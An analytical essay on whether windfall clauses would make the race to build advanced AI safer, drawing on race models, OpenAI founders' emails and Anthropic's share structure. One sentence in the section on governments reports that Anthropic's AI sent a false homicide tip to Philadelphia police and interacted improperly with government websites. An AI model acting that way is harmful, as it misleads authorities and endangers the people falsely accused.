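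Signing probably makes a company somewhat less attractive to investors, but the disadvantage may be small enough to accept. Anthropic's share sale offers some evidence. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that introduced the company to investors, states that Anthropic must balance investors' financial interests against a public purpose. Axios had predicted that this status could lead some investors to value the shares less. Buyers also knew that 5% of the company's shares were going to the benefit fund. Even so, Canelakes reports, Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, and raised a record $81.3 billion.

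A 5% stake is a larger commitment than it may seem next to a windfall clause. Under the 2020 schedule, a company would not owe 5% of its profit until it earned about $1.6 trillion a year at 2026 levels. But the comparison is limited because Anthropic controls its fund, and investors might have paid even more without it. Investors might also react differently to a contract that could eventually require a company to give up 20% or 50% of each additional dollar of profit. Developers could avoid putting themselves at a disadvantage by signing an agreement that takes effect only once all their rivals have joined, since investors would then have no competitor without the same obligation to choose instead.

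## Would shrinking the prize make the race safer?

In the best-known mathematical model of an AI race, a windfall clause makes the winner more careful, and the developers who sign can end up better off. But the effect is small at the rates proposed in 2020. In a typical race between two developers, pledging 10% of the prize lowers the risk of disaster from about 22.9% to 21.2%, while pledging 50% lowers it to 13.2%. These figures assume that every developer joins and that developers care about something other than the money they keep. If a company cares only about that money, the effect can vanish.

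### The race without a pledge

The model by Armstrong and colleagues, which first circulated in 2013 and appeared in a journal in 2016, describes each developer by two numbers, capability and safety. Capability is how fast the developer could build the AI if it took no precautions. The model draws this number at random, with every value between zero and some maximum equally likely. Safety is the level of precaution the developer chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It is also the probability that the developer's AI will work as intended if that developer wins the race, so a winner with a safety of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

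Each developer's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow development, and the highest score wins. If the maximum capability is high, talent and resources mostly decide the race, and a developer gains little by skipping precautions.

A developer gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins without a disaster, the developer gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, losing to a rival is half as bad for the developer as a disaster.

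Suppose that enmity is 0.5, that two developers know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6, the follower could overtake it by dropping its own safety to just under 0.4, for an expected payoff of about 0.4. Staying behind would give the follower a 60% chance of 0.5, or 0.3, so it would overtake. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.4. The follower would then have to go down to 0.2 to get ahead, and its expected payoff would be 0.2 whether it overtook or stayed behind. Since the follower no longer gains by overtaking, the leader doesn't need to cut its safety further.

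In general, if the leader's safety is *s* and its lead is Δ, the follower gets *s* − Δ by overtaking and (1 − *e*)*s* by staying behind. The two are equal when

*s* = Δ ÷ *e*

and this is the highest safety the leader can afford, up to the maximum of 1. The more capable developer always wins, but a close rival forces it to win carelessly.

There is some behavioural evidence for this kind of pressure. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and attitudes to risk alone did not explain their decisions. But an AI company has far more at stake than a participant in an experiment.

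To get the overall risk of disaster, Armstrong and colleagues average over all the leads that chance might produce. With two developers and a maximum capability of 2, their formula simplifies to

disaster risk = *e*/2 − *e*²/12

which is 22.9% at an enmity of 0.5. Each developer is equally likely to win or lose, so its expected payoff is the 77.1% chance of safety times the average of 1 and 0.5, or about 0.58.

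This figure depends heavily on what the developers know. If each knew only its own capability, the risk would be 18.8%. If neither knew even that, both would choose complete safety, because cutting precautions would not improve their odds of winning enough to justify the danger. A windfall clause would then have no risk to reduce. Real developers have partial knowledge of each other's capabilities, since they can test each other's released models but not the ones still in development.

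### What the pledge changes

Bova and colleagues add two quantities to this model. The pledged share, τ, is the fraction of the prize that the winner must give away. Donation enmity, *d*, is how much a developer minds this part of the prize going to the chosen causes, on the same scale as enmity. The developer values the donation as much as keeping the money if *d* is 0, and not at all if *d* is 1.

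With a pledge of 50% and a donation enmity of 0.2, the winner keeps half the prize, worth 0.5 to it, and values the donated half at 0.4, so its payoff falls from 1 to 0.9. The loser gets 0.25 from its rival's half of the prize and 0.4 from the donation, because it values the good causes equally whoever pays for them. Its payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.65.

Winning used to be worth 0.5 more than losing, and it is now worth 0.25 more. Dividing this by the winner's payoff of 0.9 gives 0.28, which takes the place of enmity in the formula for safety. Algebraically, the pledge

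- multiplies payoffs by 1 − τ*d*, and
- multiplies enmity by (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τ*d*).

A leader that is 0.2 ahead can then choose a safety of 0.72 instead of 0.4. The table gives the averages over all possible leads.

| Pledged share | Enmity after the pledge | Disaster risk | Each developer's expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | 22.9% | 0.58 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 21.2% | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 13.2% | 0.67 |
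| 90% | 0.06 | 3.0% | 0.77 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0.80 |

In this example, developers do better the more they give away. At a 50% pledge, about three-quarters of the gain comes from the lower risk of disaster. The rest comes from the donation itself, which developers prefer to a rival's victory.

The pledged share corresponds to the average rate under the 2020 schedule, which is about 10% when profits equal 2% of gross world product (the second row of the table) and about 18% when they equal 10%. An 18% share would leave the risk at 19.8%. A clause meant to improve safety would need much steeper rates.

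### Would developers still want it once they knew who was ahead?

Bova and colleagues measure developers' willingness to join by how much they could dislike the donations and still prefer to pledge the entire prize. Such a pledge removes all reason to race and guarantees each developer a payoff of 1 − *d*, where *d* is its dislike of the donations, or "donation enmity". In the worked case, developers would otherwise expect 0.58, so they prefer the pledge as long as *d* is below 0.42.

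That limit rises as the race becomes more dangerous. With five developers instead of two, the risk without a pledge is about 45% and the expected payoff only 0.33, so developers would accept a donation enmity of up to 0.67. They would join even if they preferred a rival winning to the money going to the chosen causes. Higher enmity and a lower maximum capability have a similar effect, because both leave developers with less to lose by giving up the race.

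This assumes that the developers sign before they know their capabilities. Once they know, a leader in a close race still has a strong reason to support the clause. With a lead of 0.2 and no pledge, its expected payoff is 0.4. A pledge of about 65% would let it adopt complete safety and raise its payoff to 0.87. It would prefer this to a pledge of 100%, which would give it 0.8. It might therefore try to renegotiate a very strong clause, but it would not want to abolish the clause.

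Bova and colleagues conclude from results like this that firms "rarely wish to withdraw their support" when they learn each other's capabilities. That is too strong for the worked case. In about 56% of races, the leader is ahead by 0.5 or more and is already completely safe, so a pledge costs it money without making it safer. Under a 50% pledge, the leader would be better off without the clause in about 60% of races. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that an already-safe leader loses by joining. But when they average outcomes to compare early and late signing, they still count such a leader as willing to sign, even though it would accept only a pledge of zero.

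The developer most certain of winning has the strongest reason to leave the clause. This threatens the clause's original purpose of sharing the money more than it threatens safety, because almost all the leaders who would want to leave would be careful anyway. The contract therefore has to bind a developer even after it wants to leave.

### Everyone has to join

In all these calculations, either every developer has signed or none has. Bova and colleagues would guarantee this with an assurance contract, which takes effect only if all competitors join, so that no developer can benefit while leaving the payments to others.

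If only one developer in the worked case pledges 50% and the other pledges nothing, disaster risk still falls, to about 18.5%, because both developers now care less about which of them wins. But the signatory's expected payoff falls from 0.578 to 0.574, while its rival's rises to 0.669. A joint agreement would give each of them 0.672, so the rival gets nearly all the benefit of one without promising anything. The signatory's loss is tiny, but it has no selfish reason to go first.

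Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a comparable weakness in unilateral slowdowns. In a simulated race between three labs, a slowdown by one lab achieved only 27% of the risk reduction that a rule for all three would achieve. Its rivals slowed down too, but only part of the way.

If every developer has to sign, any one of them can block the agreement by refusing, and a developer confident of its lead has a reason to refuse. The contract would also have to define who counts as a competitor and what happens when someone founds a new company or a foreign laboratory catches up. Unanimity becomes harder as the number of developers grows, which is also when the agreement would be most useful. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety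 towards speed.

If a clause lapses when one rival stays out, the public could also get nothing from a winner that was willing to pay. One compromise would be a modest pledge that binds each signatory whether or not its rivals join, plus a much larger one that takes effect once they all have.

### A developer needs something else to lose

The worked case gives donations a value of 0.8 per unit, which is generous. If a company instead cares only about its own profits, a donation is worth nothing to it, so donation enmity is 1 and the factor that shrinks enmity becomes (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τ), which is 1. The pledge then has no effect on safety, however large it is.

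This happens because the pledge shrinks what the company stands to lose in a disaster as much as what it stands to win. Suppose the prize is $1 trillion and the company would get nothing if it lost the race. By cutting corners, it accepts a greater risk of losing $1 trillion in return for a better chance of gaining $1 trillion. After a 50% pledge, both sums are $500 billion, and the gamble is as attractive as before.

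*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a more elaborate race with the same property. Two firms continually choose how fast to develop their AI, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. Pledging a fixed percentage of all profits would multiply every payoff in this model by the same amount, so firms that valued only what they kept would behave as before. A pledge whose percentage rises with profits might still slow them, because it would take a larger share of the extra profit from more advanced AI.

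The textbook economic model of contests seems to contradict this. In it, rivals spend money to win a fixed prize, and each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Two equally matched rivals will each spend a quarter of the prize, or $250 billion if it is worth $1 trillion. If the winner must give half of it away, each will spend $125 billion. Spending falls in proportion to the prize, even though the rivals are entirely selfish.

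The difference arises because rivals in the textbook contest risk money they already have, which a pledge doesn't make less valuable to them, while developers in the race model risk only the prize itself. A pledge can therefore slow a selfish developer if racing also endangers something the pledge doesn't cover, such as an existing business. For example, a company might have a business worth $1 trillion, which would survive a rival's victory but not a disaster, and stand to gain another $1 trillion by winning. Losing is then half as bad as a disaster, so enmity is 0.5. If the company must give away half the new $1 trillion, winning leaves it with $1.5 trillion and losing with $1 trillion. Enmity falls to a third, and disaster risk falls from 22.9% to 15.7%, even if the company doesn't care about the causes it would fund.

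Today's leading developers have valuable businesses, and their staff and founders presumably do not want a catastrophe, so the extreme case of a company with nothing else to lose is unlikely. But the clause would work better on an established company than on a start-up betting everything on one breakthrough.

The textbook result is about spending, though, and lower spending does not necessarily make the race safer. A developer with a smaller budget might cut safety research along with everything else.

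In Gan's simulation, a smaller prize lowers the risk of catastrophe. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to put into making its AI more capable. Putting in less leaves more time for safety research before the AI becomes dangerous. One lab wins a commercial prize, and every lab also has a business that it keeps unless there is a catastrophe. In the main scenario, the prize makes up half of the industry's total value, the labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. When the prize makes up only a quarter, capability research falls to about 8% and the risk falls to 48.7%.

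This effect looks large, but it requires a large pledge. To cut the prize from half of the industry's value to a quarter, a windfall clause would have to remove two-thirds of the prize. A 10% pledge would weaken the incentive to compete for the prize by only about 5%. Gan took the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses it as an illustration. When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead, competition for the prize explains less of the danger. More of it comes from each lab ignoring the harm its speed does to the others, which a smaller prize would not fix.

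The original race model also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for all developers. If a disaster mainly hurt the developer that caused it, perhaps through lawsuits, losing the race would be relatively safe, and the follower would have less reason to overtake. Even without a pledge, a leader that was 0.2 ahead could then choose a safety of 0.7 instead of 0.4. If the disaster mainly hurt the public, developers would have less to fear, and a windfall clause would not make them take the public's losses into account.

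Finally, Bova and colleagues assume that the prize can be divided, which is true of profits but not of a prize that includes control over powerful AI.

### Sharing the prize with the loser

In some recent models, the rivals share the prize with each other instead of giving part of it away. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) treats a windfall clause this way. Two players decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can. The first to deploy pays a fixed investment and keeps most of the AI's value, while the other receives a share *S*. Both lose the same amount if there is a disaster.

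Suppose the investment is $100 billion, the AI has a 90% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each player $1 trillion. If the winner takes everything, a player will deploy once the AI is worth $111 billion, because going first is then better than going second. Including its own expected loss from a disaster, however, the player would break even only at $222 billion, and the two players together would gain only above $333 billion. They deploy too early because each would suffer the disaster no matter which of them caused it, so the possible loss doesn't affect whether a player prefers to go first or second.

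Tan calculates the share that would delay deployment until it benefits the players jointly:

*S* = (1 − π)*D* ÷ (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*)

Here π is the probability that the AI is safe, *D* is the cost of a disaster to each player and *I* is the investment. The share is one third in the example, but it would be 49.8% if a disaster cost each player $100 trillion, so the winner and loser would have to do almost equally well.

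For the same effect on the race, a windfall clause that gave the money to outside causes would have to take twice as much as one that paid the loser. A dollar paid to the loser narrows the gap between winning and losing by two dollars, because the winner has a dollar less and the loser a dollar more. A dollar given to charity narrows it by only one dollar, if both players value the charity equally. The one-third share would therefore become two-thirds, and the 49.8% share more than 99%. Paying the loser is a more efficient way to make a race safer, but the public would receive none of the money.

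In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) objects that a windfall clause needs an outside authority that can compel payment, and that no authority has such power over rival states. The objection is stronger against Tan's clause, which is a kind of treaty, than against a contract between companies that answer to the same courts.

Models also differ on whether a race this dangerous would need a clause to slow it. In Tan's model, making the disaster worse never deters anyone, because the rival will deploy an equally risky system anyway and so waiting does not reduce the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing even without a pledge, because the leading firm can pause while safety research catches up, and a rival that is behind adds no danger until it draws level. When the risk is low, however, both firms race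 forever. Restraint is also harder to sustain if firms can hide how advanced their AI is.

The second account seems to better fit a race with a clear leader, and Tan's a race in which two developers are about to finish together. A clause would be most valuable in a close race, where the developers could not rely on fear of disaster to restrain them.

Other recent work supports the idea that smaller prizes help. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. When the winner's advantage is smaller, a less severe loss of control is enough to make both states prefer to keep pausing. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms race for AGI when the market exceeds a critical size, even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. A clause that reduced what the winner could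 keep might bring a market back below that size. Neither model includes a windfall clause, so applying their results to one is an extrapolation.

### Can the promise be both cheap and effective?

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing costs a company little because a windfall is unlikely. The argument about racing assumes that the prospect of a windfall influences how carefully the company works. These claims appear to conflict. A company that hardly thinks about the windfall when it signs will hardly think about it when deciding how much testing to do, so giving away half of it will not change the company's behaviour.

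Bova and colleagues reply that a company can sign long before the promise affects its behaviour. The expected cost of signing depends on how likely a windfall is at the time, but the effect on the race depends on the share pledged, once a windfall is close. A company with a 1% chance of a windfall today might pledge half of it at little expected cost, then find ten years later that the contract had halved the prize it was racing for.

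This is a good reply for companies that sign early, but the leading developers have probably missed the time when a strong pledge was cheap. Under the assumptions behind the corrected $1.08 billion estimate of the clause's cost, a pledge of half the profit would cost about $5.5 billion, which a large technology company could afford. For a developer with a 20% chance of the same windfall starting in ten years, the same pledge would cost about $2.1 trillion, more than Anthropic was worth when it went public.

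Companies might still sign if they believed the race model, since in that model the lower risk of disaster is worth more to them than the profits they give up under a strong pledge. But a company would have to agree that it was in a dangerous race and that its own precautions would be inadequate without the pledge. If it thought its AI was safe, it would expect the pledge to cost it money without making disaster less likely.

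Signing early does not help if the pledged share is small, and the 2020 rates are low partly so that signatories can compete with companies that have not signed. An agreement that took effect only if every rival signed would remove that reason for low rates. It could therefore set much higher ones, although requiring every rival to sign would also make the clause hardest to agree on.

Even a strong clause would do little to discourage developers from racing to release each new model before their rivals, because the profits at stake are often far below the $126 billion at which the 2020 schedule starts to require payments. If a company skips safety tests to win customers this year, the clause gives it no reason to stop unless it sees the release as a step towards a windfall.

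## What if developers are racing for power rather than money?

A windfall clause does little to slow a developer that wants control over powerful AI more than the profits from it. If money is only a fifth of the prize, pledging half the profits lowers the risk of disaster in the race model from about 22.9% to 21.2%. If money is the whole prize, the same pledge lowers it to 13.2%. OpenAI's founders wrote about wanting both money and control, and the founders of Anthropic and Meta have kept a much larger share of the votes than of the stock. But these companies still depend on investors and staff who want to be paid, so the clause would have some influence on them, though it would have the least on governments.

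### The objection

Suppose a company builds an AI that does research, writes software and plans operations better than any group of people. The company would earn a great deal by selling access to it. It would also decide who could use the AI and for what, and could keep the best version for itself. If the technology were powerful enough, this control might bring political or military power that no amount of money can buy today. A windfall clause would take part of the company's income but leave these decisions with the company. A developer racing to gain this control, or to stop a rival from gaining it, would have almost as much reason to hurry as it would without the clause.

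O'Keefe and colleagues accept the premise, writing that the clause "distributes windfall profits from AI but does not distribute control of it". They sympathise with people who do not want such a technology in private hands, and allow that fully distributing control might turn out to be right. But they mostly set that question aside as harder than the one about money, and argue only that the gains should be widely shared. That is a reasonable limit for a proposal about fairness, but it doesn't support the argument that the clause would reduce racing, which works only if the clause takes away whatever developers are racing for.

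Paying the distributor in voting shares might get round this, but O'Keefe and colleagues proposed shares without votes, mainly for a legal reason. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the *Revlon* decision of 1986 obliges a board to seek the best price when control of the company is about to change hands. A clause that would give a nonprofit a controlling stake could trigger this duty, and the nonprofit would pay nothing for the stake.

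A company that already has a controlling shareholder would have more freedom, because that shareholder can usually sell to anyone. But the law makes an exception for buyers who plan to loot the company, and O'Keefe and colleagues think a charity that meant to take out the company's assets would probably count as one. Non-voting shares avoid the whole problem.

This explains why the nonprofit should not get a majority of the votes, but not why it should get none. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves note that a minority stake would not trigger the *Revlon* duty. A nonprofit with 20% of the votes could sometimes decide a vote at a company with many small shareholders, though not at one whose founders hold a majority.

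### How much weaker the pledge becomes

Bova and colleagues assume that the prize is "divisible and fungible", so the winner can hand over any fraction of it. They mention that the prize could be market share or economic power instead of profit. But a windfall clause transfers only money. Let *m* be the fraction of the prize that is money, and suppose the winner keeps the rest, which is control. A developer that pledges a share τ of its profits then gives away only

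*m* × τ

of the whole prize, and this product takes the place of τ in the model's formulas. With *m* at 0.2, a pledge of half the profits works like a pledge of 10%.

The table applies this to the same two-developer race as before, in which the risk without a pledge is 22.9%. Enmity is 0.5 and donation enmity is 0.2.

| Share of the prize that is money | Disaster risk if the winner pledges half its profits | Disaster risk if it pledges all of them |
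| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 13.2% | 0% |
| 50% | 18.4% | 13.2% |
| 20% | 21.2% | 19.4% |
| 5% | 22.5% | 22.1% |

At the rates proposed in 2020, the effect would be even smaller. A company with profits equal to 10% of gross world product would owe about 18% of those profits. If money were a fifth of the prize, that would lower the risk only to 22.3%.

Nobody has measured *m*, and it varies with what a developer wants as well as what the technology can do. A general might value an AI almost entirely for the power it provides, while a pension fund might value the same AI almost entirely for its income.

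The table may also be too kind to the clause, because it assumes that a developer minds a rival's wealth and a rival's control equally. A developer that distrusts its rival's values might not care how rich the rival gets, but care a great deal about what the rival does with its AI. Giving away money would do nothing about that fear. If *e*₁ is the enmity a developer feels about a rival getting the money and *e*₂ the enmity it feels about a rival getting control, then enmity after the pledge is

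(*m*(1 − τ)*e*₁ + (1 − *m*)*e*₂) ÷ (1 − *m*τ*d*)

where *d* is donation enmity. The pledge shrinks only the first term on top.

For example, suppose money is a fifth of the prize, and enmity is 0.1 over money and 0.6 over control. Overall enmity is then 0.5, so the race starts at the same risk of 22.9%. If both developers pledge all their profits, the gap between winning and losing shrinks from 0.5 to 0.48. But the winner's payoff also shrinks, from 1 to 0.96, and 0.48 divided by 0.96 is still 0.5, so the risk stays at 22.9%.

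If the developers did not mind a rival's wealth at all, but their enmity over control were 0.625, the same pledge would raise the risk slightly, to 23.8%, because each would fear the other's victory as much as before and have a little less to lose in a disaster.

Signing would probably do little to reduce the distrust itself, since a cheap promise is weak evidence of a company's values.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote

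Some of the best evidence about developers' motives comes from years of private messages made public through a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later started a competitor, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for abandoning its charitable mission.

In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The message is about who would build AI and doesn't mention profit. It is also a clear case of enmity leading someone to enter a race.

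Control became the main issue in 2017, when the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a business. OpenAI (2024) published emails from those talks in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. By its account, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, complete control and the post of chief executive. Two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, objected that Musk's terms could lead to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create one. They also had doubts about Altman and asked how AGI was connected to his political goals.

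Musk's emails are milder than OpenAI's summary of them. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly, and he expected to end up with about a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen. OpenAI chose which emails to publish while Musk was suing it, and it had a strong motive to make him look power-hungry. The emails are still good evidence that the founders treated control as separate from their shares and could not agree on how to divide it. We can't tell from them how much danger any of the founders would have accepted to get control.

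The same emails show that money mattered. Sutskever and Brockman admitted they had let the prospect of "financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They had not pressed Musk about control because they thought their own stakes were good enough. The prospect of money had made them less concerned about power, at least for a while.

Brockman's private notes from 2017 show both motives. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes an entry in which he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He added that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". In May 2026 Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026).

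Musk's lawyers chose the notes to make Brockman look greedy, and OpenAI chose the emails to make Musk look domineering, so the record may exaggerate both motives. Still, it is hard to read these documents and conclude that either motive was absent.

### What leaders say about the frontier

Leaders often explain why they are racing by pointing to someone they trust less. In January 2018 Musk warned OpenAI's other founders that without dramatic action "everyone except for Google will be consigned to irrelevance". In a February 2023 text message published by Internal Tech Emails (2026), Altman assured Musk that OpenAI had kept Google and everyone else off a path to "unilateral control over AGI".

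Altman returned to the theme in public after an alleged arson attack on his home in April 2026. According to PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*, he wrote that the race had a "ring of power" dynamic that made people do crazy things, and he blamed the idea of "being the one to control AGI". Later that month, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) raised the prospect of a small group holding power in the future.

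Such statements are weak evidence of the speaker's motives, because anyone who wants power can claim to be keeping it from someone worse. They are better evidence of what leaders fear from their rivals, and in the race model that fear makes a developer cut its precautions.

Some statements point towards caution. In early 2018 Brockman urged Musk to adopt a "better red than dead" outlook, meaning that OpenAI should accept a rival's victory rather than risk destroying the world in a close race. A developer that really held this view would have low enmity and would need less restraint from a windfall clause. But Brockman wrote this when OpenAI was a small nonprofit, and a company weeks behind a rival would find it much harder to keep to.

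### Who holds the votes

Voting rights are harder to fake than statements. When Anthropic prepared to go public in 2026, it created five classes of common stock and offered only one for sale (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Its seven founders jointly hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). The chief executive, Dario Amodei, owns only about 2% of the company (The Next Web, *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*). Amodei has said that the other six founders hold similar stakes, so the seven would have a majority of the votes with roughly 14% of the stock.

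Other developers have similar arrangements. Mark Zuckerberg has more than half the votes at Meta with less than 15% of the shares, and Musk received shares with extra votes before SpaceX went public in June 2026.

Founders who set up their companies this way clearly want to keep control of decisions, but they don't necessarily want power over the rest of the world. Founders of ordinary technology companies do the same, and The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* describes the purpose as protection from outside shareholders. A founder who wanted to delay a profitable product for safety testing would need that protection too.

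The founders' majority at Anthropic is also limited, because it covers general shareholder matters while a separate trust elects most of the board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

The founders' pledges to give away 80% of their shares are stronger evidence. A founder with 2% of the company who kept that pledge would be left with 0.4%, or about 40 cents of every extra $100 of profit. A windfall clause that took half the profit would reduce this to 20 cents. That difference seems unlikely to change how fast the company works. But the founders can revoke their pledges, and they may still care a great deal about money that will go to causes they choose.

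### What governments want

Governments have strong reasons to care about AI that are unrelated to company profits. In July 2017 Musk sent the other founders an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan's purposes included homeland security, surveillance, farming and manufacturing. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," Musk wrote. Brockman agreed and set out three stages for OpenAI: a nonprofit, then a business, and finally a "Government project", with question marks in place of a date.

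The exchange shows that these founders took seriously the possibility that a state would end up in charge. It is weaker evidence of what any government planned.

The American government has so far left AI companies to make their own plans for sharing wealth, while claiming more authority over security. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the police in Philadelphia and interacted improperly with government websites. The White House then told AI companies that reporting security incidents and repairing any harm was "not optional". This demand is much less than an attempt to control the technology. It shows only that the government treats some of what AI companies do as a security matter, which a pledge to share profits would not address.

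### Control still costs money

The weakest part of this objection is its assumption that power and money are separate. Building the most advanced AI takes a great deal of capital, and most people who provide that capital want a return. In 2017 Sutskever thought AGI might need less than $10 billion of hardware in total. By the end of 2018 Musk was telling OpenAI that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

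Donors could not have paid for this. In January 2018, Brockman reported that OpenAI's fundraising had found some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments. So even a founder who cares only about control has to offer investors a share of future profits. If every developer had signed a strong windfall clause, that share would be worth less to investors, and all developers would find it harder to raise money.

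Investors also lose much of their leverage once they have paid. Shareholders who dislike how Anthropic's founders run the company cannot outvote them, but they can sell, which lowers the share price and makes the next round of fundraising more expensive. A developer could ignore that pressure if it already had enough computing power to finish the race, or if a government were willing to pay for it.

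Staff may have more influence. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that AI companies have protected their boards from ordinary shareholders but not from "superstakeholders", meaning workers and suppliers with a large stake in future profits. Its main example is from November 2023, when the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman as chief executive. Many employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, and he was reinstated within days. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him soon left.

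The board had legal control but lost it to employees who could quit. If those employees acted to protect the value of their shares, a windfall clause would weaken the kind of pressure that can overrule a cautious board. The episode doesn't show whether they did, because they may also have acted out of loyalty to Altman or because they thought the board had made a mistake.

Profit can also buy influence. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that extreme wealth brings political power, so a clause that left a company less rich would make it easier to regulate. Organisations that received the money could also lobby against the company. In the race model, suppose money is a fifth of the prize and a quarter of the value of control depends on having the profits to spend. Money is then effectively 40% of the prize, and a pledge of half the profits lowers the risk to 19.4% instead of 21.2%.

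But AI might weaken the link between profit and power. A company that had AI to do its research, lobbying and legal work would need less money to get its way. It might also keep its best AI for its own use instead of selling access. It would then gain more control while earning less and owing less under the clause. In the top bracket of the 2020 schedule, a signatory owes 50 cents on each extra dollar of profit but nothing on the power it gains by keeping its AI to itself. The clause would therefore give a developer that wanted power a slight incentive not to sell access, which is the more worrying choice.

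### Whom would a pledge move?

A pledge would most affect an established company whose shareholders can replace its managers, because such a company wants the profits and could lose its existing business in a disaster.

Outside investors in a young AI company also want money, but a pledge would not influence those who don't value the donations and have nothing else at stake. It would have more influence on a pension fund with shares in thousands of other companies, because the fund has more to lose. Employees probably fall in between, since much of their wealth may be in the company's shares but they would also have to live through any disaster.

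Founders who control their companies and have promised away most of their wealth would respond much less. They would mainly notice that investors had become less generous. A founder who was also convinced that a rival couldn't be trusted with the technology might not respond at all.

State-backed developers are the hardest case. The 2020 report's definition of a firm includes nations, but O'Keefe and colleagues focus on private companies. They say other kinds of developer would need a measure other than profit, though they do not propose one. An AI system that a military uses for its own operations could be enormously valuable to the state without earning any money, so its owner would owe nothing under any schedule based on profit. A private signatory could end up in the same position if a government took over its work, as Brockman thought might happen to OpenAI.

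A single rival that wants power rather than money can undo much of a pledge's effect. Suppose a company interested in money pledges half its profits while racing a state that wants only control and pledges nothing. In the model, the leader's safety depends on how eager the follower is to overtake. When the company leads, the state is as eager to overtake as before, so the company can be no more careful. When the state leads, the company is somewhat less eager to overtake, so the state can be more careful. Overall, the risk falls only from 22.9% to 21.7%.

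### Sharing control directly

If control is most of the prize, sharing control should do more for safety than sharing money. Suppose again that money is a fifth of the prize and that enmity is 0.5 over both parts. An agreement that gave the loser enough say over the winner's AI to halve enmity over control would reduce overall enmity to 0.3 and the risk of disaster to about 14%. Pledging every dollar of profit would reduce both by much less.

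One way to share control is through votes. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a proposal for a "Sovereign Automation Fund", in which a government or nonprofit would buy shares in AI companies and give the voting rights to a wide group, perhaps everyone in the world. Nobody could sell these votes. Buying enough shares would be extremely expensive, and boards often have defences called poison pills to stop anyone from acquiring more than about 10% to 15% of a company. The share structure at Alphabet, Google's parent company, would rule out a meaningful stake. The same is now true at Anthropic, where someone who bought every publicly traded share would still have fewer votes than the founders. A windfall clause could instead require founders to give up their majority once profits reached a set level, but they would have to agree to this in advance.

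VandeHei and Allen describe three plans that AI leaders put forward in October 2026. Anthropic would put shares in a fund that it controls, Musk would give every American child a share of SpaceX, and Altman has suggested giving the American government 5% of OpenAI. The plans differ over who should receive the wealth, but none would give outsiders enough votes to decide how a company develops its AI.

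Anthropic's trust shows that a company can separate control from money, since the trustees choose most of the directors but receive no shares. However, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that the trustees elect one another, and that only the company and large enough groups of its stockholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms. The trust gives the public and rivals no say, so a competitor that feared what Anthropic might do with powerful AI would have little reason to fear it less.

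A joint project would deal with the rivalry more fully, because developers that built the AI together would not be racing each other. But they would have to settle in advance who could direct the AI, who could stop it and what would happen if they disagreed. OpenAI's founders tried to settle questions like these in 2017, when there were four of them and the company had about 55 employees. The talks collapsed, and Musk left the board five months later.

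## Who would control the donated money, and could that make the race worse?

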